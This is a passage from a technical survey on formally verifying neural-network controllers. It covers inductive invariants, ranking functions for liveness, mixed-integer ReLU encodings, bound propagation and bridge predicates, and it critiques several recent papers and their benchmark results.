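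This correction adds little to the encoding. The mixed-integer program that Hosseini and colleagues use for bounded formulas already has separate variables for the environment and the memories at each step, and constraints linking each step to the next, so requiring two steps to be equal only adds linear equations. They warn that the algorithm needs exact sets, because over-approximations could overlap where the true sets do not, but the example above shows that even exact sets are not enough.

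The distinction matters for Hosseini and colleagues' pendulum experiment because the uncertain initial position gives many initial states. A recurrent agent has to swing the pendulum up until its free end reaches a height of at least 1 − ε. The experiment covered three networks and four values of ε, with a maximum depth of 20 steps. If the program tested for equality along a single path, a "False" result means that the pendulum can miss the target forever. If it tested only for overlap, a "False" result could come from two different starting positions and would need to be checked again.

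The searches were also slow. For a network with one recurrent layer of 20 units, they took about 2,200 to 6,900 seconds. For a network with two layers of 10 units, three of the four cases reached the 10,000-second time limit.

### Guarantees with a fixed horizon

Much recent work on neural controllers computes sets of states rather than individual paths. This handles uncertainty well because one set can cover every disturbance. But most of the tools stop after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, so their guarantees hold only up to that point.

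*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) studies a single feed-forward controller in an environment that may add a disturbance from a given set. The system's definition includes a number of steps T. A system counts as safe if every run reaches a goal within T steps and avoids the unsafe states from step 0 to step T.

The strategy, which dates from March 2026, handles the second requirement by over-approximating the states that the system can reach at each of the first F steps. It also works backwards from the unsafe states for B steps, where F + B = T, and over-approximates the states from which some disturbance could lead to an unsafe one. If none of the forward sets contains an unsafe state, and the last one does not overlap any of the backward sets, then no run can reach an unsafe state by step T, but a run might still reach one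 at step T + 1.

The benchmarks had horizons of 20 steps (two seconds of model time) for a cart with a rotating actuator, 50 steps (ten seconds) for a simple car model called Unicycle, and 10 steps (one second) for the attitude of an aircraft. For the largest Unicycle network, the forward method alone took 2,928 seconds to check both requirements, while FABRIC took 385 seconds to check reaching the goal and 409 seconds to check avoiding the unsafe states. FABRIC was slower overall on the other benchmarks. It took about twice as long as the forward method for the largest aircraft network, and both methods took only seconds for the cart.

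*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents a faster method, CLIPPER. It uses branch-and-bound, which splits any problem it cannot solve directly into smaller cases. CLIPPER first computes linear bounds on the states over the horizon. If these are too loose to prove the property, it splits the range of a state variable at some step, or the range of a neuron's input, and computes new bounds for each part. The proof is complete when the bounds prove the property for every part. In the benchmark tests, CLIPPER split only the ranges of state variables, because the loose bounds came mainly from the dynamics and not from the networks.

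The tests used 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. CLIPPER certified six of the eight specifications that hold. CORA, an established reachability tool and the closest competitor, certified five.

| Problem | Steps | Time covered | CLIPPER's running time | CORA's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 20 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
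| Unicycle | 50 | 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 30 | 3 s | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Navigation, standard controller | 30 | 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 30 | 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 5 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | 40 s | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Akinwande and colleagues point out that an inconclusive result does not mean the system is unsafe. These problems also contain very little uncertainty about the environment. Only the Unicycle model's description includes a non-zero disturbance, which changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. Most of the uncertainty is in the initial state.

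Some of the specifications would naturally be always-properties. The cart's four state variables should stay between −2 and 2, and a car with adaptive cruise control should keep a safe distance from the car in front. In the cruise-control problem, the car in front brakes from about 32 metres per second. By the model's equations, it is still travelling at about 23 metres per second after five seconds, when the certificate ends, so the certificate covers only part of the manoeuvre. A longer horizon would cover more of it, but the computation would take longer and the bounds could become looser because CLIPPER describes each reachable set as a box. When the true set rotates, the box includes states outside it, and the next step carries them forward.

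A fixed horizon is sufficient if the task ends within it. Akinwande and colleagues also study an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits an obstacle. They bound the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle at each step until the speed has fallen to zero with some distance left, after which there are no more steps to check. A horizon is also sufficient if the computed set at the last step lies inside the initial set, because the same argument can be repeated from there. In that case the union of the computed sets is an inductive invariant. The Unicycle problem does not meet this condition, because the car starts about ten units from the origin and has to end up close to it.

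## Which temporal specifications an invariant can settle

The rule for inductive invariants proves always-properties, and with small changes it also settles several other kinds of specification. Hosseini and colleagues compare bounded path checks, lassos and invariants on four temporal operators. For each operator, they ask whether each method can show that a system satisfies the formula (S ⊨) and whether it can show that the system does not (S ⊭).

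| Method | Answer | Release ψ R φ | Always □φ | Until ψ U φ | Eventually ◇φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded paths | S ⊨ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Bounded paths | S ⊭ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Lassos | S ⊨ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Lassos | S ⊭ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Invariants | S ⊨ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Invariants | S ⊭ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

A tick means that the method can settle some formulas of that form and returns "unknown" for the rest. For example, a bounded check proves ◇φ only if every path reaches φ within the depth searched, and an invariant proves □φ only if someone finds a suitable one. A cross means that Hosseini and colleagues rule the method out for that form.

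The entries for bounded paths depend on what the first few steps of a path can decide. They can confirm ◇φ or refute □φ, but not the other way round. Until and release can go either way. For instance, ψ U φ is true once φ occurs, provided ψ held at every earlier step, and it is false once ψ and φ both fail at a step before φ has occurred. (The bounded formula that Hosseini and colleagues print for release has ψ and φ exchanged. It should require φ at every step up to some step i, and ψ at step i.)

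A lasso is only one path, so it cannot prove any specification in the table, but a lasso that refutes ◇φ also refutes ψ U φ. The paper's procedure for release has a gap. It looks for a lasso on which ψ never holds, then checks separately whether φ can fail within some number of steps, and the two checks may find different paths. Suppose φ holds and ψ does not in a system's initial state, and the system can either stay there forever or move to a state where both hold and then to one where φ fails. Every path satisfies ψ R φ, yet both checks succeed and the procedure returns "not satisfied". A correct refutation needs a single path on which φ fails before ψ has held, which a bounded check can find without a lasso.

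### The entries for invariants

□φ has a tick because the invariant rule proves it directly. Release follows because □φ implies ψ R φ. For example, if an oven door always stays locked, it stays locked until the cleaning cycle ends.

To refute ◇φ ("eventually") or ψ U φ ("until"), an invariant I has to exclude every state that satisfies φ. The rule then proves □¬φ, so φ never holds on any path, and both formulas are false because they require φ to hold at some point. This can succeed where a lasso search fails. For example, when x starts at 0 and grows by 1 at every step, the set x ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant that refutes ◇(x ≤ −1), but a lasso search finds nothing because x never repeats a value.

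The same trick would technically refute □φ and ψ R φ as well, since both require φ at the first step. But it would work only if every initial state violated φ, and then checking one initial state would be enough to refute either formula.

### "Not satisfied" and "never true"

Refuting ◇φ through □¬φ proves more than necessary. Compare

S ⊭ ◇φ: some path never reaches φ,

S ⊨ ¬◇φ: no path ever reaches φ.

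The second claim implies the first, as long as the system has at least one path. The two are equivalent if it has exactly one path, but uncertainty usually creates many. In the water tank, for example, the lasso at level 5 refutes ◇(x < 2.1). The rule cannot refute it, because other paths drop below 2.1 and no inductive invariant can exclude those levels.

We can fill this gap by weakening closure. Let J be a set of joint states that contains at least one initial state, contains no state satisfying φ, and gives each of its members at least one successor in J. Starting from that initial state, the environment can always choose a successor in J, so some path avoids φ for ever. For the tank, J needs only the state where level and stored reading are both 5. *Sound and Complete Witnesses for Template-based Verification of LTL Properties* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2024) uses "at least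 one successor" conditions to find errors in programs. This condition is harder to check than ordinary closure, because a solver has to show that every state in J has a successor in J instead of searching for a single step that leaves J.

The word "or" also requires care when there are many paths. Suppose x starts at 0 and grows by 1 or 2 at each step. Every path has x equal to 2 or 3 at step 1 or step 2. But x may be 1 at step 1 and may be 4 at step 2, so neither step meets the condition on every path, and a program that tested each step separately would miss the property. Hosseini and colleagues reduce bounded formulas to such single-step tests when they present their algorithms. This is enough for "and", but for "or" the solver has to evaluate the whole formula on each path.

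### Always, within k steps

So far φ has been a condition on a single state. The rule also works if φ is a bounded formula, such as "the goal occurs within k steps". Inclusion and closure stay the same, and entailment becomes the condition that every run that starts in I satisfies φ. This is sufficient because at any step t of a path, the state sₜ lies in I and the rest of the path is a run from sₜ, so φ holds at step t.

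A bounded check can test this version of entailment if it starts from I instead of Init. It must start from the joint states, because the next k steps depend on the agents' memories as well as the environment's state. Hosseini and colleagues state entailment for the environment's states alone, which is enough only when φ concerns a single state.

Take a robot with a battery charge x between 0 and 10, which starts full. If x is at least 2, the robot works and uses between 1 and 2 units. If x is below 2, it recharges to 10 in one step. The set [0, 10] is closed. From any charge in it, the robot is full again within nine steps. One of the slowest cases starts at 9 and uses 1 unit at a time, which takes eight steps to reach 1 and a ninth to recharge. This proves

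□◇≤⁹(x = 10),

which means that at every moment, for ever, a full charge is at most nine steps away. The proof needs one closure check and one nine-step check.

This works because the deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A finite run can violate a safety property beyond repair, while any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. "The robot will eventually recharge" is a liveness property. With a deadline of nine steps, ten states in a row without a full charge are a violation. Henzinger (1992) similarly observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that, in real-time systems, a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, whereas a response at some unspecified time is a classical liveness property.

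### A direct rule for release

The table's route to ψ R φ goes through □φ and fails if φ is violated after ψ has held, even though release permits this. A weaker closure condition avoids the problem. We need a set I such that

- Init ⊆ I,
- e(I ∩ ¬ψ) ⊆ I, so steps from states in I where ψ is false end in I,
- every state in I satisfies φ.

These conditions prove ψ R φ because every path satisfies one of the two cases in the definition of release. Each path starts in I and cannot leave I before reaching a state where ψ holds. If ψ first holds at step T, the states s₀, …, s_T all lie in I and therefore satisfy φ. If ψ never holds, the whole path stays in I, so φ always holds.

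For example, a robot starts at the 0-metre mark of a corridor and moves forward by up to 1 metre per step. A sensor detects the robot and opens a door when it is at 5 metres or more. The robot must not be beyond 6 metres at any step up to and including the first one at which it is detected. So ψ is x ≥ 5 and φ is x ≤ 6, where x is the robot's position in metres. The set [0, 6] meets the weaker condition because a step from below 5 ends below 6. It does not meet the ordinary condition because a step can lead from 6 to 7, and □(x ≤ 6) is false.

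The rule is also complete, meaning a suitable set exists whenever ψ R φ is true. One such set consists of all states that some path reaches without passing through an earlier state that satisfies ψ. Each state in this set must satisfy φ, or the path that reaches it would violate the formula.

Release can also express half of "until". The formula ψ U φ requires that ψ holds for as long as φ has not occurred, and that φ occurs. We can write the first requirement as φ R (ψ ∨ φ), where ∨ means "or", and prove it with the rule above. The second is ◇φ. *A Modular Program-Transformation Framework for Reducing Specifications to Reachability* (2025) cites a theorem by Maretić, Dashti and Basin that every formula of linear temporal logic can be split this way, into a conjunction of a safety formula and a liveness formula. The paper adds that, in practice, any safety formula can be turned into a question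 about reaching a bad state. Invariants can then address the safety half, but the liveness half needs another method.

### Why "eventually" needs a measure of progress

An inductive invariant cannot by itself prove ◇φ, which says that φ eventually holds, unless φ holds at the start. We can show this by changing the system so that, at every step, it may also stay in its current state. Any inductive invariant of the original system is also one of the new system, because staying in the same state cannot lead out of a set. But the new system has paths that never leave their initial state, so ◇φ is false in it unless φ holds at the start.

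The missing ingredient is a ranking function, a number that measures how far the system still has to go. Let I be an inductive invariant, let V(s) ≥ 0 for every s in I, and let ε be a fixed positive number such that

V(s′) ≤ V(s) − ε

for every state s in I that does not satisfy φ and every successor s′ of s. If the first n states of a path all fail to satisfy φ, then V has fallen n times and 0 ≤ V(sₙ) ≤ V(s₀) − nε. Hence n is at most V(s₀)/ε, and the path must reach φ by then. The inequality covers every successor, so the environment cannot prevent this.

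Suppose x follows the step from example A, x′ = 0.5x + w with w between −1 and 1, but can start anywhere in [−10, 10]. The goal is |x| ≤ 3. Let V = |x|. Outside the goal, |x′| is at most 0.5|x| + 1, so V falls by at least 0.5|x| − 1, which is more than 0.5. Since V is at most 10 at the start, taking ε = 0.5 shows that every path reaches the goal within 20 steps. The slowest path takes only three steps, with |x| going from 10 to 6, 4 and then 3.

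V must fall by at least a fixed amount ε at every step outside the goal. If the goal is |x| ≤ 2 instead, V still falls at every step outside it, but with w = 1 throughout, x takes the values 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, and never reaches 2. The falls shrink towards zero, so no ε works.

The invariant matters too, because it limits the states from which V has to fall. In example B, the memory h adds to x at each step. If x again starts in [−10, 10] and the goal is |x| ≤ 4, the invariant 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5 guarantees that V falls by more than 0.5 at every step outside the goal. Without the invariant, we would have to consider the state x = 5, h = 10, from which |x| rises to at least 11.5.

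Every later state of a path also lies in I, so the argument can restart at any step and therefore proves □◇φ, meaning that φ holds infinitely often. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) states a condition of this type for non-deterministic systems, and combines several functions for cases where no single function of a chosen form works. If we need φ only once, I need only be closed under steps from states where φ is false, as in the rule for release: e(I ∩ ¬φ) ⊆ I. If every state in I also satisfies ψ or φ, this proves ψ U φ.

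Chatterjee and colleagues describe ranking functions as a complete method for proving that programs terminate, but their programs choose between finitely many options at each step. With infinitely many options, ranking each state by a single number may not be enough. Suppose the first step sets x to any positive number and each later step subtracts 1. Every path reaches x ≤ 0, but the ranking function V would need a starting value larger than every number. Pairs of numbers solve this case because the first entry falls from 1 to 0 when the system chooses x, and the second then counts down.

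Liveness properties can also be proved without ranking functions. *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* (2021) discusses ways to turn a liveness property into an always-property of an enlarged system. In a finite system, a process must end if no state can occur twice, and adding variables that store an earlier state makes the absence of repeats an always-property. An infinite system can run forever without repeating a state, so the method groups its states into finitely many classes and checks whether a class can recur. The process must end if no class can recur, but the result is inconclusive if one can, since a process that ends may still take more steps than there are classes.

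Another alternative is the transition invariant, a set of state pairs that includes (s, s′) whenever a path leads from s to s′. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) recommends transition invariants for liveness and calls the use of ordinary invariants for this purpose "inherently conservative".

### Progress proofs for neural controllers

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir et al., 2024) applies the idea to a spacecraft that must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. One function V provides both the invariant and the ranking. V is at most β in every initial state and at least α > β in every unsafe state. From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, V decreases by at least ε at the next step. The states with V ≤ β therefore serve as I, and these conditions prove "safe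 until docked".

The controller and V are both neural networks with two hidden layers, which have 20 units each in the controller and 30 each in V. A training loop adjusts both networks until a verifier finds no state that breaks the conditions. Within 12 hours, training produced single certificates only for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. Mandal and colleagues then chained certificates so that each controller steers the craft into the region that the next one covers. A chain of five extended the range to 11 metres in a little over 5.7 hours. They set ε to 10⁻⁷, so a fall of 1 in V could take ten million steps, and the certificate proves that docking happens but gives no useful deadline. In simulations, most of the networks they tried docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

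This model has a single agent without memory and no disturbance. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, study teams of robots and lines of vehicles in continuous time. For each agent, they train one function to show progress towards its goal and another to keep it in a safe set. The conditions on these functions account for the agent's neighbours.

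### A neural network as the invariant

A certificate can be a neural network even if the system contains none. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) uses neural certificates for digital circuits written in SystemVerilog, a hardware design language. The method accepts any formula of linear temporal logic. An earlier version, *Neural Model Checking* (2024), learned only ranking functions and could not prove safety properties.

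The method first translates the negation of the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads a run of the circuit step by step. Some of the automaton's states are marked, and a run violates the formula if the automaton can visit marked states infinitely often while reading it. To prove the formula, it is enough to show that this cannot happen. The certificate gives every combination of circuit state and automaton state a whole number, and it comes with a threshold κ:

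- Every initial combination has a value of at most κ.
- From any combination with a value of at most κ, no step raises the value.
- If the automaton's state is marked, the step lowers the value by at least 1.

The combinations with values up to κ form an inductive invariant, and the values within that invariant form a ranking function. The circuit has finitely many states, so the value cannot fall forever and the marked states occur only finitely often.

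Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that starts at 0. Signal a is on while the count is below 60, and signal b is on when it equals 60. To prove the liveness half of a U b, they use a certificate that starts at 61 and falls by 1 with each tick, reaching 1 when b comes on. For the safety half, the invariant excludes the automaton state that is reached if both signals are off at any moment before b comes on.

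A solver computes the network's weights from a list of sample steps, which is empty at first. A second solver then searches all possible steps for any that break the conditions. If it finds any, the method adds them to the list and the first solver recomputes the weights. The method begins with linear functions and adds neurons only when these fail. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, while the full method solved 87%.

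The benchmark has 634 tasks on eleven designs, including a display controller, a serial transmitter and a thermocouple reader. Each task has a time limit of five hours. The table shows how many tasks each tool solved. The first three competitors are established tools that do not use neural certificates.

| Type of formula | Tasks | Neural certificate | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC | *Neural Model Checking* |
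|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 | not applicable |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 | 172 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 | not applicable |

The new method solved 554 tasks in total, only slightly more than nuXmv's 540, but its advantage in speed was much larger. On the combined formulas, it beat the fastest competitor on 61% of the tasks and was at least 100 times faster on 43%. All 16 of its failures on safety formulas were on one design, a bus controller. It also solved none of the 16 liveness tasks for a load-store unit, 15 of which the 2024 method had solved. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that the designs are of textbook size.

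Hosseini and colleagues do the opposite, using neural networks to control the agents and an ordinary set of joint states as the invariant. A neural certificate for such agents would raise two difficulties that do not arise with the circuits. First, real-valued states allow a quantity to decrease forever by ever smaller amounts, so the conditions would need a fixed minimum decrease ε or whole-number values with a lower bound. Second, the solver that checks a step would have to handle the agents' networks and the certificate's network at the same time.

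## Checking closure when the step contains neural networks

A solver tests whether a set I is closed by searching for a state in I with a successor outside I. The search covers only one step, but every agent's network runs in that step.

If I is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each variable, the search becomes a series of optimisation problems. A successor lies outside the box if some variable passes one of its two limits. The solver can therefore take one limit at a time and work out how far a step from inside the box can push that variable. For the interval [−2, 2] in example A, it maximises

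x′ = x − 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + w

subject to −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, −1 ≤ w ≤ 1, a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x). The maximum is 2, and the minimum is −2, so the interval is closed. The two ReLU equations are the difficult part, because they are not linear.

### Encoding a ReLU with linear inequalities

Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose we know limits l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u. We add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, and require

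- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − l(1 − b)
- y ≤ ub

If b = 1, the first and third inequalities give y = z, and the second then gives z ≥ 0. If b = 0, the second and fourth give y = 0, and the first then gives z ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore describe y = ReLU(z) exactly. This is the big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that often stands in for −l and u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake prove that it is correct in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). Hosseini and colleagues also name the big-M method, but print y = bz in place of the last two inequalities. That condition describes the same function but is not linear, because it multiplies two variables.

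Each ReLU needs at most one binary variable. If s agents have k ReLUs each, one step needs up to sk binary variables, plus any for the environment's piecewise-linear description. For example, four agents with 64 ReLUs each need up to 256. A bounded check of ten steps would need ten times as many, whereas a closure check needs only the variables for one step, even though its guarantee has no time limit.

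Each binary variable doubles the number of possible settings, so solvers try to avoid checking them all. They first let each b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear problem they can solve quickly. Its solution gives a bound on the true maximum. If the bound is good enough, the check is finished. Otherwise, the solver sets one variable to 0 and then to 1, and bounds each case separately.

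How good the first bound is depends on l and u. With b between 0 and 1, y can take any value from ReLU(z) up to the straight line

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In example A, the limits −2 and 2 give a₂ ≤ (2 − x)/2, and the linear problem has the maximum x′ = 2. This proves the upper limit without trying any settings of the binary variables. If we carelessly use the limits −10 and 10 instead, we get a₂ ≤ (10 − x)/2 and a maximum of 4. The solver then has to split on the binary variable of a₂ to bring the bound back to 2. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) notes that such weak bounds can severely slow the solver down.

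### Bound propagation

The limits l and u usually come from bound propagation, which computes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. The simplest form uses interval arithmetic. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite to find the lowest possible value. It then applies the ReLU to both results and passes them to the next layer.

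Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the method with a small recurrent network. Its two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and may change at every step. The network computes

y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and updates its output z, which starts at 0, to ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z). Interval arithmetic gives y₁ a range from 0 to 1 and y₂ a range from 0 to 2, so z can rise by at most 1 per step. This proves that z ≤ 2 holds after two steps, but not after three.

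In fact, z always stays at 0 because y₁ is never greater than y₂. Interval arithmetic misses this because it combines y₁ = 1, which requires x₂ = 1, with y₂ = 0, which requires x₂ = 0. It over-approximates because it treats quantities that depend on the same inputs as independent.

Linear bound propagation keeps part of the connection by bounding each quantity with a linear formula in the inputs instead of a number. Here y₂ equals x₁ + x₂, since that sum is never negative, and the line through the ends of the ReLU's graph gives y₁ ≤ (1 − x₁ + x₂)/2. Subtracting, we get

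y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.5.

So z rises by at most 0.5 per step, and the method can prove z ≤ 2 for four steps.

The final test in Algorithm 1 of Hosseini and colleagues checks a linear condition at only two corners of the computed box, the one where every variable is lowest and the one where every variable is highest. This can miss violations. For example, if the condition is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and both variables run from 0 to 1, both corners pass, but the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 violates the condition. The correct test uses the highest value of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lowest value of each variable with a negative one. The two corners are enough if the condition limits a single variable, as in most of the paper's benchmarks.

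### What an over-approximation can prove

Let ê(I) be a computed set that contains e(I) and possibly other states. If ê(I) ⊆ I, then e(I) ⊆ I, so I is closed. The extra states can make this test fail even when I is closed.

If ê(I) is not contained in I, the test is inconclusive, because the states outside I may not be reachable in any step. A computed set may also include violations of the property that cannot actually occur, so Hosseini and colleagues require their invariant algorithm to return "Unknown" instead of "False" when it works with propagated bounds. Refuting the property requires an actual path to a violation, which the exact encoding can provide.

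### Fixing binary variables in advance

Bound propagation also shrinks the exact encoding. If the input z of a ReLU cannot be negative anywhere in the region under study, its output y equals z. If z cannot be positive, y = 0. Either way, the ReLU is "stable" and needs no binary variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this use of bounds "adaptive splitting", although it removes the need to split on stable ReLUs.

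In their recurrent network, the input of y₂ is never negative, so y₂ is stable. The intervals don't determine the signs of the other two ReLUs' inputs. Over three steps, the stability of y₂ reduces the number of binary variables from nine to six and their possible settings from 512 to 64.

The smaller the region, the more ReLUs are stable. In example A, neither ReLU is stable on [−2, 2], but on [0, 2] both are, with a₁ = x and a₂ = 0. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a classifier of handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Their program took 3.5 seconds per image on average when it computed the bounds for only the permitted changes to that image. When it computed them for all valid images, it took 58 seconds, and the average number of cases in the search rose from about 2 to 650. The program could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs because most were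 stable. An invariant has to cover an agent's whole working range, so we should expect fewer stable ReLUs in a closure check than in these image checks.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the combination on a landing craft in wind, steered by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. They checked whether the craft's tilt would be within a given limit after exactly t steps. Bound propagation alone gave a result almost instantly for one and two steps, but could not settle any case beyond three steps. For ten steps, the plain mixed-integer program took between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds, depending on the limit, and the version with propagated bounds took between 396 and 553. The propagated bounds therefore made the program three and a half to four times as fast, less than the "order of magnitude" the paper reports for longer runs.

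Training can also produce networks with fewer unstable ReLUs. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) adds a penalty for unstable ReLUs and wide bounds to the training objective. This penalty and a related one shortened solving times by up to four orders of magnitude on optimisation problems with an embedded network. The tests did not include agents in a loop.

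### Separating actions from the states that caused them

A simpler way to handle the networks is to compute the range of their actions first and then check the environment on its own. Hosseini and Lomuscio did this in their 2023 algorithm for a single recurrent agent. It takes the property C itself as the candidate invariant, computes a set "acts" of the actions that the agent might take in C, and tests whether

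τ(C, acts) ⊆ C.

This pairs every state in C with every action in the set, including actions that the agent takes only in other states.

Example A shows how much this loses. We can treat its two agents as one network with two outputs and let C be |x| ≤ r. At x = r the network outputs a₁ = r and a₂ = 0, which pushes x down. But the test also combines x = r with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = r, the actions for x = −r, which push x up. The next state can then be as high as

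r + 0.5r + 1 = 1.5r + 1.

This bound is greater than r for every r, so no interval passes the test, although every interval with r ≥ 2 is closed. Even without the disturbance, the bound would be 1.5r. The test can succeed only if the environment stays in C under every action in the range. One such environment is x′ = 0.5x + 0.1a with |a| ≤ 1, which is stable by itself and where the actions are only small corrections.

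The printed algorithm also doesn't check that the memory stays in the range it uses, which it finds by working backwards through the network from C. Suppose x starts at 1 and h at 0. The agent updates its memory to h′ = ReLU(x + h) and outputs a = h′, the environment moves to 0.5x + 0.25a, and C is |x| ≤ 1. The algorithm uses the range h ≤ 1, because these are the memories that the output layer maps into C. The actions then lie between 0 and 2 and the next x between −0.5 and 1, so the algorithm returns "True". But the memory grows to 1, 1.75 and 2.56, while x goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.81 and then 1.05, which violates the property. The algorithm would have to check that no observation from C can take the memory out of its range. An invariant over joint states, as in the 2025 paper, includes this check in the closure condition.

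### Bridge predicates

Zhou and Tripakis also separate the network from the environment, but they keep a link between states and actions. They call the link a "bridge predicate". Let f be the network and let Env(x, a, x′) be true if the environment can move from x to x′ under action a. Instead of one large closure formula, they prove two smaller ones:

I(x) ∧ a = f(x) ⇒ Bridge(x, a),

Bridge(x, a) ∧ Env(x, a, x′) ⇒ I(x′).

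The first formula concerns only the network, so a tool for neural networks can handle it, and the second concerns only the environment, so a general logic solver can handle it. If both hold, I is closed. Every closed set has a suitable bridge, because the left-hand side of the first formula can serve as one. But that choice saves no work, because it makes the second formula the same as the original problem.

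Zhou and Tripakis use a counter to show why the bridge must mention the state. The counter s runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again. The network outputs −1 if s is 0, 1 or 2, and outputs 1 if s is 3. The environment resets s to 0 if the action is at least 0, and otherwise adds 1. The set 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is closed. The most precise bridge that mentions only the action is "a is −1 or 1", but this permits s = 3 with a = −1, which leads to 4. The bridge

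(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1)

rules out that pair, and both formulas then hold.

Their algorithm builds such bridges automatically by cutting I into pieces:

1. Start with I as a single piece.
2. For each piece, use bound propagation to compute a box that contains every action the network takes there.
3. Ask the logic solver whether any state in the piece, combined with any action in the box, can lead outside I. If not, the piece is finished.
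4. If every such combination leads outside I, stop and report that I is not closed.
5. Otherwise, cut the piece into smaller ones and return to step 2.

The finished pieces and their action boxes form the bridge. Within each piece, the algorithm pairs every state with every action, as the 2023 algorithm does for all of C. But a small piece has a small range of actions, so the pairing includes fewer combinations that cannot occur in the system.

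In example A, consider a piece of width d at the upper end of [−c, c], with d ≤ c. There a₁ is at least c − d and a₂ is 0, so the computed upper limit for x′ is

c − 0.5(c − d) + 1 = 0.5c + 1 + 0.5d.

The true maximum is 0.5c + 1. The limit exceeds it by 0.5d because it treats actions and states within a piece separately. The limit is at most c only when d is at most c − 2, so the interval [−3, 3] closes with six pieces of width 1. The algorithm, which halves pieces, also ends with six, but of different widths. For [−2.1, 2.1], the outermost pieces can be no wider than 0.1. For [−2, 2], no width is small enough. That interval is closed, but steps from its ends can reach its ends again, which leaves no slack, so the algorithm would keep cutting forever.

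A person can also write the proof that connects a result about the network to a result about the whole system. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), a network verifier proves a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and a theorem prover then uses that condition in an inductive proof about the whole system. One such proof, for an environment that changes continuously, is about 1,200 lines long.

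### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis compared their method with a check of the whole closure formula by Z3, a general logic solver. The test system is an object in a two-dimensional maze with position (x, y). A feed-forward network with two hidden layers outputs a direction (a, b), and the environment moves the object to

x′ = x + 0.1a, y′ = y + 0.1b.

The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. It should always stay within 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. The candidate invariant, supplied by hand, is a slightly smaller rectangle, 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. The network should also steer the object to a goal, but no proof of this was attempted in the experiments.

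In the non-deterministic version, the environment multiplies each move by a number c between 0.5 and 1 to represent noise. Zhou and Tripakis trained new networks for this version. The table gives the times in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Units in the two hidden layers | Z3 alone, deterministic | Z3 alone, non-deterministic | With bridge, deterministic | With bridge, non-deterministic | Cuts, deterministic | Cuts, non-deterministic |
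|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.59 | 39.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 × 40 | 113.69 | 296.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 × 48 | 410.14 | 3,002.20 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.76 | timeout | 0.42 | 0.46 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 × 64 | timeout | timeout | 0.76 | 0.61 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 × 128 | timeout | timeout | 2.21 (not closed) | 1.43 | 64 | 28 |
| 2 × 256 | timeout | timeout | 1.68 | 1.18 | 27 | 23 |
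| 2 × 512 | timeout | timeout | 3.04 | 2.30 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 × 1024 | timeout | timeout | 1.94 | 5.23 | 38 | 102 |

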